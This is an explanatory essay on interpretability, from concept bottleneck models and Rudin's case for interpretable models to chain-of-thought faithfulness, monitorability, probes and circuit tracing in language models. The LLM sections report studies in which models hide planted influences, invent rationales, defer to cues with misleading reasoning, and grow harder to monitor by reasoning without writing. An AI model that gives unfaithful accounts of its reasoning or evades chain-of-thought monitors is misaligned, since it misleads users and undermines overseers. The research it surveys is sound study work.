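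The first stage of a concept bottleneck model usually produces a probability for each concept. When developers train both stages together, the decimals can come to carry other information, a problem called *leakage*. Rudin cites a pneumonia detector that had learned to use the word "portable" in X-ray images, which identified the type of machine. A concept bottleneck model with leakage could output 0.99 for fluid when the word appears and 0.91 when it doesn't, and the second stage could use the difference to adjust the risk. The radiologist would read both numbers as "fluid present". Rounding the concepts to yes or no prevents most leakage, but it also discards information about doubtful cases, so accuracy may fall.

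### Rudin's argument

Rudin's case for using interpretable models in place of explained black boxes can be set out in four steps:

1. An explanation produced after training cannot be completely faithful to a black box.
2. In high-stakes decisions, unfaithful explanations cause harm.
3. For many of these decisions, an interpretable model is about as accurate.
4. Organisations should therefore use the interpretable model.

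Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten. It can also match the model's predictions while using different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS recidivism scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a surrogate can use race to match the scores of a model that never uses it. Rudin prefers to call such results "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

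This argument is convincing for surrogates, but post-hoc methods can also produce narrower claims. The counterfactual "The lender would have approved Ana with a clean payment history" is exactly true, and anyone who can query the model can check it. Rudin instead objects that the most useful counterfactual describes the change that is easiest for the applicant, and the lender rarely knows which change that is. If the lender publishes an interpretable model, applicants can work this out for themselves.

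The second step is strongest when someone has to combine the model's output with other knowledge. A judge can see from the RiskSLIM points that the score leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, which is easy to miss with COMPAS. But inaccurate predictions also cause harm. The pneumonia researchers chose logistic regression, which ranked patients less accurately than the neural network but could be checked. Whether that was the right choice depended on how many other dangerous patterns the neural network contained, which nobody could count.

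### Many models of nearly equal accuracy

Rudin offers a technical reason to expect the third step to hold. The *Rashomon set*, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, contains every model that predicts almost as well as the best one:

{ *f* : error(*f*) ≤ lowest error + ε }

where ε is the loss of accuracy that someone is willing to tolerate. With limited data, very different models can be nearly tied. If the set is large and varied, Rudin argues, it probably contains a simple model too. This should happen most often where outcomes are noisy. Nobody can foresee exactly who will be arrested or default on a loan, so elaborate models soon run out of patterns to exploit.

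By this argument, a simple model is likely to exist but not guaranteed, and it can be hard to choose among the models in the set. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that additive models of similar accuracy can have quite different curves. Two models may disagree about Ana, and their overall accuracy gives no reason to prefer the one that refuses her. Rudin regards the variety as an advantage, because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them.

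Several direct comparisons support Rudin. In a 2018 competition on credit data from the scoring company FICO, the organisers asked for a black box with an explanation, but Rudin's team entered an additive model and won a prize. Interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes. In the larger of Caruana and colleagues' two studies, the GA2M had an AUC of 0.783, against 0.784 for boosted trees. On the pneumonia data, its AUC was slightly higher, at 0.858 against 0.849. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

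Newer competitors now outperform these models. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name that compares methods on 51 carefully selected tables. It ranks them by Elo, a rating in which a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. The results below come from *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tabular foundation model of the same name. The last column shows how much lower the error of each dataset's best method is than that of the listed method, averaged over all 51 datasets.

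| Method | Elo | Best method's error is lower by |
|---|---|---|
| TabAbax (foundation model, 11th of 99 entries) | 1,676 | 11% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees, tuned and combined) | 1,400 | 17% |
| EBM (tuned and combined) | 1,254 | 21% |
| Random forest (default settings) | 1,000 | 28% |
| Linear model (tuned and combined) | 988 | 34% |

By these ratings, an EBM would beat CatBoost on about 30% of datasets and TabAbax on about 8%. However, Elo measures how often a method wins, not by how much. The last column implies that CatBoost's error is roughly 5% lower than the EBM's, and TabAbax's roughly 11% lower. If an EBM had an AUC of 0.85, CatBoost's would be about 0.857 and TabAbax's about 0.866. A bank with millions of customers might well ask its supervisor to accept a less explainable model for a gain of that size. The EBM entry combines several EBMs, so it is harder to read than a single one.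 With default settings, EBM scores 1,192.

Benchmarks like this one may not predict the gap in real use. TabArena splits each dataset at random, whereas a lender uses data on last year's borrowers to make predictions about next year's. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report on another foundation model, finds that such models now lead on standard tables, but tuned conventional neural networks still do best on data split by time or group. Rudin adds that testing on a fixed dataset hides one of the main benefits of readable models. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, but interpreting the results helped the team correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions far more.

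The choice of interpretable model matters less than one might expect for yes-or-no decisions. Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods, and no black-box models, on 216 datasets. EBMs and a method that searches for short formulas did best at predicting quantities. In classification, EBMs had a slight lead and a method called naive Bayes did badly, but the rest had no consistent ranking. The methods that search hardest for small models took much longer to train.

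### Where no readable equivalent exists

The trade-off worsens when outcomes depend on many inputs at once. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) observes that GAMs stay competitive on tabular data, especially on small datasets, but lose accuracy when complex interactions dominate. Adding terms that combine three or four inputs would help, but people cannot easily read their graphs.

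In images, sound and text, complex interactions are normal, and the network has to build its own intermediate features. Prototype networks show that image classifiers can keep some readability, but nobody has an equivalent for a large language model. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, prefer interpretable models where feasible but acknowledge that many modern models, including language models, have no known interpretable design. For such models, the only tools available are often after-the-fact methods, such as sparse autoencoders that look for recognisable features inside a trained network. The Rashomon argument does not help here, because no one has found a simple model that comes close to the best language models, even though one would be valuable.

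*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model for tabular data that estimates the curves of an additive model in a single pass. The large network is needed only to produce the curves, and users can then read the predictions from them.

### When a readable model misleads

Even an exact and simple model can mislead people. Suppose again that applicants own a car exactly when they have sufficient income. The lender could then replace the term 30*I* with 60*I* − 30*C*, where *C* is 1 for car owners, without changing any current applicant's score. A loan officer who read the new formula would conclude that car owners are worse risks, although nothing in the data supports this. Ana, who owns a car and scores 60, could sell it and be approved with a score of 90.

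Additive models with correlated inputs have the same weakness. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing an input and retraining can change the curves for the others, and they caution against reading the curves as causal effects. Rudin accepts that correlated inputs make linear models unstable, and suggests that experts use the resulting freedom to choose a sensible version. That works only if the experts notice the problem. Tests of faithfulness would not detect it, because the formula with the car is perfectly faithful to itself.

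Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule fits the evidence better, because the accuracy gap between the two kinds of model varies by dataset and an organisation can measure it only by training both. Neither rule would be hard to meet for COMPAS, since according to Rudin its documentation suggests that the score would be an interpretable model if the company published it.

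## Explaining large language models

Nobody has found a readable replacement for a large language model, so understanding one requires explaining the model itself. Feature attribution is an obvious place to start. A language model takes in text as words and word fragments, called *tokens*, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. It adds one token to the text and repeats the calculation. Because each step has a numerical output, software can attribute a share of that output to every earlier token.

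Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads Ana's file and writes a recommendation. If the file has 1,000 tokens and the recommendation has 300, attributing each new token to all the earlier ones produces about 345,000 numbers, too many to interpret one by one. Looking at a single token doesn't help much. If the text ends "Her payment history is a concern. I recommend refusal", most of the attribution for "refusal" may go to the sentence before it, which the model itself wrote. Measuring the effect of removing part of the file is also hard, because the model then writes a different recommendation and there is no obvious way to subtract one text from another.

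The problem is worse for software agents. By an agent's fortieth step, most of its input may consist of its own earlier messages and the results of its actions. Weights on that input do little to explain why the agent chose a particular action at step three.

Attribution also leaves out the steps between input and output. If a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", attribution can show that "capital" and "Dallas" both made that answer more likely. It can't show whether the model worked out that Dallas is in Texas or had memorised a similar sentence. Researchers therefore also study what the model writes about its own reasoning and what happens inside the network.

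### Reasons given after the answer

The simplest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one. The model generates the explanation in the same way as any other text. Because the explanation comes after the answer, it cannot have contributed to the answer, and it is not guaranteed to match how the model produced it.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often rationales name a cause that they had planted. They used *reasoning models*, which write out their working before they answer. One of their 50 questions asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and Einstein was on more than 99% of the lists. The researchers then inserted a sentence telling the model to avoid Einstein at the start of its working, as if the model had written it. Some of these sentences gave a mild reason, such as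 that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name, and others gave an outrageous one, hatred of humans. Afterwards the researchers asked why Einstein was missing.

| Model | Reason planted | Lists that still had the expected item | Rationales that named the planted reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mild | 44% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Outrageous | 26% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | Mild | 7% | 71% |
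| Qwen3-235B | Outrageous | 8% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | Mild | 14% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | Outrageous | 8% | 1% |

Most of the other rationales were made up. A common one for leaving out Einstein was that the list prioritized scientists who had worked mainly in the 20th century, even though he had too.

These percentages probably overstate the problem somewhat. The researchers seem to have asked the follow-up question after every altered run, including runs where the item was still on the list and there was no omission to explain. This matters most for DeepSeek-R1. A planted thought is also an unusual cause, and developers train models not to express hatred of humans. Still, Qwen3-8B seldom named even the mild reason, which was harmless to repeat.

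### Reasoning written before the answer

A *chain of thought* is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Unlike a rationale written afterwards, it can affect the answer, because the model reads its own text as input while generating the rest. The planted sentences removed the expected item from most of the lists, which confirms this effect. But a chain of thought may still leave out other things that influenced the answer.

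The standard check for such omissions is the *hint test*. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added features to prompts that pushed models towards a particular answer, such as a pattern in the position of the correct option in the example questions. Models of the time, including GPT-3.5, often followed the push and then wrote reasoning that supported the answer on other grounds. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, applied the test to reasoning models as follows:

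1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that favours a different answer, for example the opinion of a Stanford professor.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the cued answer.
4. Have a second language model judge whether the reasoning attributes the switch to the cue. Merely repeating the cue doesn't count.

The score is the share of switched cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the cue. One question asked which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. Without a cue, the model correctly answered "Mississippian". When the cue was a professor favouring "Hohokam", the model noted in one chain of thought that Mississippian seemed the best fit but deferred to the professor. In another, it asserted that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds, which would mislead a reader about both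 archaeology and how the model reached its answer.

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the professor in 59% of the cases where it switched its answer, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's ordinary model. Two other reasoning models scored 47% and 68%, and no ordinary model exceeded 13%. Models acknowledged other cues less often. When the user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", hardly any model, reasoning or ordinary, attributed its change of answer to the user's reply. Models change 1% to 5% of their answers even without a cue, so some switches are unrelated to it, but the cues usually changed 10% to 30%.

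Chua and Evans suspect that training explains much of the difference. Developers train ordinary models partly with a *reward model*, which scores whole responses by how much people would like them. DeepSeek-R1 learned mainly from whether its final answers were correct, so its reasoning did not have to appeal to people. When Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as a stand-in for a reward model, it strongly preferred chains that left out the cue. This evidence is indirect because they had no access to the developers' actual reward models.

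The largest of these tests, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), ran 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably score higher. Young scored the same cases twice, once with Claude Sonnet 4 judging whether the reasoning relied on the hint, and once with software that looked for telltale phrases and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

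| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer in an earlier conversation" | 36% | 69% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 54% | 97% |
| An answer key hidden in the question's metadata | 70% | 60% |
| The answer that the automatic grader expects | 78% | 81% |
| An answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79% | 88% |

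(The sixth hint, which moved the favoured answer to the first position, rarely changed an answer.)

When the hint is a professor's opinion, changing the scoring method shifts the result by more than 40 percentage points, probably because a chain of thought can mention the professor without giving the opinion as a reason. DeepSeek-R1's score also varied widely between studies, from 39% in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues to 59% in Chua and Evans's test with the professor cue and 75% in Young's. Young attributes the difference from Chen and colleagues' result to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A faithfulness percentage therefore means little unless the hint and the judge that produced it are also reported.

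It also matters which part of the output the user reads. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87% of the chains of thought but only 29% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. If the lender's employee saw only the final recommendation, a note in Ana's file such as "the branch manager doubts her" could determine the outcome without appearing in the stated reasons. The full chain of thought would be more likely to reveal it, but many commercial developers do not publish their models' reasoning.

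Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models systematically answered yes to both or no to both, with a coherent-looking argument each time. The researchers suggest that these models were biased towards "yes" or "no". The highest rate among commercially available models was 13%, but it was only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. This low rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that it acknowledged only a quarter of hints, because the first test measures one kind of contradiction on everyday questions, while Chen's counts only cases in which a hint has already influenced the model.

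### What a missing hint means

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A network performs vast numbers of small operations, and any readable account has to leave most of them out. A chain of thought that omits the hint may still describe other parts of the reasoning accurately.

Researchers tested three small models whose reasoning failed the hint test at least 80% of the time, and applied other checks to the failures. One check replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one, so those chains had contributed to the answer. Another check trained the model to forget single reasoning steps. For one of the models, this changed the answer in at least half of the cases they could test. A causal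 analysis also indicated that a chain can pass on part of a hint's influence without mentioning it.

Their third argument is that models often do mention the hint if they get more attempts. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it was close to 90% for one model, but below 50% for the other two. More attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata or a pattern of black squares. A high chance across 16 chains also doesn't mean that a single chain, which is all a loan officer normally reads, is likely to mention the hint. If each chain has a 10% chance of mentioning it, at least one of 16 independent chains will do so 81% of the time.

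Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a hint from a chain of thought doesn't make the rest of it false. But if the branch manager's note changed the decision about Ana, an account of her income and debts could be entirely accurate and still omit the one fact she would want to challenge. Miller observed that people expect everyday explanations to give only some of the causes, but to include the one that made the difference.

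### Whether written reasoning will stay informative

Written reasoning that falls short as an explanation can still be useful for supervision. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines *monitorability* in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A monitor, often another language model, needs only signs of what it is looking for, such as a mistake or an unauthorised action, rather than a complete account of every step. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the chain of thought did better than those that saw only actions, and that longer chains were typically more informative.

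In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models had surprisingly little control over the content of their chains of thought. It considered this good news because a chain of thought that a model can't easily shape is more likely to reflect how the model reached its answer. However, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) has since reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

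Models have needed to write out their working to solve hard problems. AISI estimates reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) indicate that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without any written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models in the test was about six minutes.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) examines the causes of such changes. Models get better at reasoning without writing when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and also with some changes to the network's design. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, and training on text generated by other models can both give models more control over their written reasoning. In March, by contrast, OpenAI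 had found that this control declined with further training. Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more capable.

Training can also make chains of thought more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards chains of thought for carrying information about the model's output. This stage improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and in some that had not been altered. However, a reader who can predict the output from the chain doesn't necessarily know what caused it. For example, a chain that opens with "This application looks weak" makes a refusal predictable without giving the reason.

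The mathematics result is especially relevant to ordinary decisions because a chain of thought is most likely to show how a model reached its answer when the model could not have answered without it. Weighing three facts about a loan applicant is far easier than solving a 40-minute competition problem, so a current model could decide Ana's case before writing anything. The reasoning it then writes could be little more than a rationale placed before the answer instead of after it.

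### Looking inside the network

The other source of explanations is the network's *activations*, the numbers its units produce for a particular input. A *linear probe* tests whether these numbers contain a given piece of information. Suppose a developer wants to know whether the lender's language model registers an applicant's gender when the file doesn't state it. The developer runs the model on files from many men and women, records the activations *h* at one layer, and fits

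*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*)

where *p* is the estimated probability that the applicant is a woman and σ squeezes the weighted sum into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe works on files that the developer held back, the layer contains information about gender in a form that a weighted sum can read.

Probes take little effort because they leave the model unchanged and need only a set of labelled examples. But they show what information is present, which may differ from what the model uses. To test whether the model uses it, the developer also has to alter the activations along the direction *w* and see whether the recommendation changes. Hao and colleagues found strong activity in directions linked to sycophancy and deception while models were inventing reasons, but the same caution applies here. Examples of deceptive and honest text can differ in other ways, and a direction that separates them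 may reflect those differences too.

A probe can find only what someone thought to look for. Reading single units doesn't solve this, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is *superposition*: the network represents more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many of them. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate the concepts again. It is a second network that translates the activations *x* into a much longer list of *features*, *a*, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

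*a* = max(0, *Ux* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Va* + *c*

Training adjusts *U*, *V*, *b* and *c* to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *aᵢ*

The first term measures how much the rebuilt activations *x̂* differ from the real ones. The second penalises active features, so that only a few respond to any one input. Suppose two units often switch on together, each with a value of 1. If every feature's direction has length 1, the autoencoder could rebuild them from two features, one per unit, with a penalty of 2λ, or from a single feature that stands for the pair, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the single feature. A larger λ gives fewer active features but makes the rebuilt activations less accurate.

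The resulting features are only numbered, so researchers name them by reading texts that activate them. They may call a feature "Texas" because it responds to Houston, the Alamo and the state's name, but the name is a guess about what those texts have in common. A list of active features also doesn't show how the model gets from one feature to the next.

### How one model gets from Dallas to Austin

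*Circuit tracing* is an attempt to follow those steps. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use a *transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and layers that process the information at each position. The transcoder learns to reproduce the output of the processing layers from features, under the same kind of two-part objective. Researchers can then replace the original units with these features and calculate how strongly each feature contributes to later ones. The result is an *attribution graph*, in which arrows between features represent these contributions.

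In a companion study, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the same team at Anthropic applied this to its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. One of their prompts was the sentence about Dallas. They sorted related features into groups by hand and found two main chains:

- "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features.
- "Capital" features activate features that promote naming a capital.

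The chains meet at features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also contains a path from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas, so the model apparently combines reasoning with something closer to memory.

The graph describes the substitute model with transcoder features, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. The researchers fixed their groups and labels first, then tested the hypothesis by changing activations in the original model.

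| Change to the original model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "name a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Name a capital" weakens, and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "name a capital" | The model completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with the "California" features from a prompt about Oakland | The model answers "Sacramento" |

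The last test is the most convincing. If the model had only memorised that sentences about Dallas end in "Austin", changing the state in the intermediate step should not have produced the new state's capital. Some of the internal effects are weaker evidence, because the method of intervention guarantees part of them. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in what the model writes.

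The same study shows that an account of a long text that treats each word as a response to the words before it can miss that earlier words were leading up to a later one. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with a line ending in "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active before the model had written the first word of that line, and suppressing them at that point changed the ending. The researchers found such planning in about half of the poems they examined.

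### How much the circuits cover

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are the successful cases, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. In a smaller test model, the full set of substitute features produced the same next token as the original model in 50% of cases, on prompts chosen to exclude easy predictions. To study a single prompt, the researchers add a correction for everything the features miss. This makes the output match exactly, but nobody can interpret the correction. The method also takes the attention layers as given, so it can show what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it.

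The graphs are also large. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes nine in ten points and a fifth of the behaviour the graph accounts for, leaving hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that training the transcoder takes considerable money and effort up front, although it can then be reused for any number of prompts. A person still has to read and group the features for each graph.

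Some of this work is becoming less demanding. *ADAG* (2026), which presents a method for automatically describing graphs in words, notes that direct interventions take a lot of computation and that researchers now often approximate them with gradients. It also cites evidence that circuits built from a model's ordinary units can be about as compact as those built from sparse autoencoder features. Using ordinary units would avoid training a second network. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to do the grouping. It recovered the middle step in 97 of 100 prompts like the one about Dallas.

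Apparently no one has published a case in which a circuit explained a loan refusal, a diagnosis or a dismissal to the person concerned. Lindsey and colleagues trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles a medical diagnosis, but only as a research example. The graph grows with the prompt, and Ana's file would be much longer than a sentence about Dallas. The lender would also need access to the model's internals, which it won't have if it rents the model from a developer that keeps them secret. For now, the most realistic use is inside the companies that build the models, where a developer who suspects that a model relies on gender could trace a few cases and test the suspicion by intervention.

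### Language models as narrators

A language model can also explain the outputs of another model. Compared with an applicant who has all three advantages, Ana's Shapley values are 0 for income, 0 for debt and −20 for payment history. Few applicants would know what to do with these numbers, but a language model can turn them into a readable sentence: "Compared with an applicant who has sufficient income, low debt and a clean payment history, your payment history lowered your score by 20 points."

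The risk is that the letter continues with claims that don't follow from the three numbers, such as "This suggests that you may have difficulty keeping up with repayments. Paying your bills on time over the coming months will improve your score." The first claim gives a justification for the model's rule, which the attribution doesn't contain. The second turns the attribution into advice, and the advice is false if the lender defines a clean history as never having paid late. Both sound like what a bank would write, so Ana can't tell them from the part that came from the model. The narrator might also drop the comparison from the letter's first sentence because it reads awkwardly, and then Ana wouldn't know what the 20 points refer to.

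A narrated explanation can therefore be wrong because the numbers misrepresent the decision model or because the text misrepresents the numbers. The second error is easier to prevent. The lender can compare every figure and causal claim in the letter with the attribution and delete anything the attribution does not support. It can also write the sentences in advance and let software choose among them, which is roughly what MYCIN did when it printed its rules in English. The toy model has only eight kinds of applicant, so eight letters would be enough. A narrator is more useful when there are too many combinations to write out or when applicants want to ask follow-up questions, but then a person can no longer check every answer in advance.

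The same difficulty arises when language models describe the internal workings of other language models. Patel and colleagues could check the 97 middle steps because they knew which state each city was in. They also had their system annotate 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia passages and used another language model to select those worth a researcher's attention. Those graphs have no known correct labels to check against, so a plausible label could be wrong at any stage, and someone would have to intervene in the original model to find out.

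## Whether an explanation is true of the model

An explanation is faithful to a model if it describes the model correctly. To be judged this way, it needs a definite meaning, but Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that attributions are ambiguous. Ben's Shapley values of 40 points for income and 10 for payment history could mean that he would lose 40 points without his income, which is false because he would lose 50. They could also mean only that income contributed more to his score than payment history did, which is true.

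Sarpong and Commey describe a faithful attribution as one that reports what the model does rather than what a human would do with the same input. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with *plausibility*, which is agreement with what people expect. A letter that gave Ana's debt as the reason would be plausible but false. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, practitioners most often evaluated explanations by comparing them with expert knowledge (44%), which mainly tests plausibility. Another 24% said they had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. An expert who rejects a strange explanation may be rejecting an accurate account of a bad model, such as the one that rated asthmatics as low-risk.

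The surrogate that wrongly refuses Ben does not match the model's outputs. But even a surrogate that matches every output may use different inputs from the model, so matching outputs is not enough to make an explanation true of the model. Rudin raised this objection to ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS.

*Stability* means that similar cases get similar explanations. If a lender cited payment history in every refusal letter, its explanations would be stable but wrong for anyone with a clean history and insufficient income. When a model's behaviour changes abruptly between similar cases, a faithful explanation has to change too.

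An explanation can be faithful to the model and still be useless. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an "explanation" that only repeats the model's output.

### Deleting inputs and keeping them

The most common tests change the input and measure how the output responds. Let *s*(*x*) be the model's score for an input *x*, and let *R* be the set of inputs that the explanation names as important. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures for text:

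comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R*)

If the model relied on the words in the explanation, deleting them should lower the score a lot, and keeping only those words should lower it very little. Other versions of this test delete or restore inputs one at a time in order of rank and average the results.

These two measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Suppose another lender gives everyone 20 points, adds 40 for sufficient income, a guarantor, or both, and adds 10 for low debt. An applicant with all three advantages scores 70.

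| Input named as the explanation | Score after deleting it | Score after keeping only it |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient income | 70 | 60 |
| Low debt | 60 | 30 |

Deleting income does not change the score because the guarantor compensates for it, so low debt ranks higher than income on comprehensiveness. Income ranks higher on sufficiency because it preserves most of the score by itself.

A third measure, *infidelity*, checks an attribution's numbers as well as its ranking. It changes the input in many ways and averages the squared difference between the predicted and actual changes in score. Ben's attribution predicts that removing income will lower his score by 40 points, removing history by 10, and removing both by 50. The actual drops are 50, 20 and 50. If the three changes count equally, the infidelity is (100 + 100 + 0)/3, or about 67. The best possible pair, 43.3 and 13.3, still has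 an infidelity of about 44, because no pair of separate contributions can represent a joint bonus. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

Deletion can also create inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a sentence without its key words or a photo with grey patches. The score may then fall because the input is odd rather than because it lacks information, so the result depends on what replaces the deleted part. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods on deletion and insertion tests is highly sensitive to this choice. A different method could rank first if a developer replaced pixels with noise instead of a realistic filling.

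One remedy, called ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the top-ranked inputs from the data and retrains the model, so that its training covers inputs with those gaps. But this tests a different model, and an outsider can't retrain the original. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of changes to the input within a set tolerance and the model's training covered inputs with such changes. Few existing models meet the second condition, because their developers would have had to plan for it.

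Some tests are too easy to pass. Sarpong and Commey note that one measure checks whether attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output, which Shapley values do by design.

### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They computed a map for a trained network, replaced the weights in its top layer with random numbers and computed the map again. They continued down the network, layer by layer, until all the weights were random. If the map still looked the same, it could not have been showing anything the network had learned.

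A second test used a network trained on images with shuffled labels. The network could still reach more than 95% accuracy on those images by memorising them, but it could not learn any real connection between pictures and labels. A useful map for this network should differ from the map for a normally trained one.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. *Guided backpropagation*, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no trained model.

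With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after random weights had replaced the trained ones in several blocks of layers, but the pattern of pixels counted for and against the label became unrelated to the original almost immediately. The outline survives because the method multiplies gradients by the input's difference from the reference, so the input's shape shows through whatever the gradients are. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst judging by eye could accept such a map from a network trained on random labels.

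Passing the test proves little, because an "explanation" that just printed some of the weights would change completely, and so pass, but explain nothing. Researchers also dispute what failure proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the images. If a photo has one prominent object, a sensible map will mostly highlight that object, whichever network produced it. The paper's experiments therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and networks trained to label each image by only one of them. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained networks clearly differed from those for a random network. This shows that the method can respond to what a network has learned, but not that it does so on ordinary photos.

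Researchers have since refined the test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes versions that average each explanation over noisy copies of the input. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) adds a baseline that the original lacked, the similarity between the explanations of different randomised models. It applies integrated gradients to a trained weather model and five randomised models. The trained model's explanations always resembled the random ones less than the random ones resembled each other. They also had almost no spatial resemblance to the input, so the problem with the bird's outline did not recur.

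Better models may not solve the problem. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) mainly reports that larger image models don't consistently produce maps that pick out the right object more precisely. That measure partly tests plausibility, since a model can use the background, and an accurate map would then highlight the background too. The paper also includes a version of the test that randomises ten randomly chosen layers.

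### Planting a known rule

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by building a model whose rule they know and checking whether an explanation finds it. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with their ten-word review classifiers, and the two-object images work similarly. The test is most straightforward when researchers write the rule themselves, because if they plant a cue in the training data instead, they first have to confirm that the model learned it. A method that finds one simple rule may still fail on a model that combines thousands of patterns.

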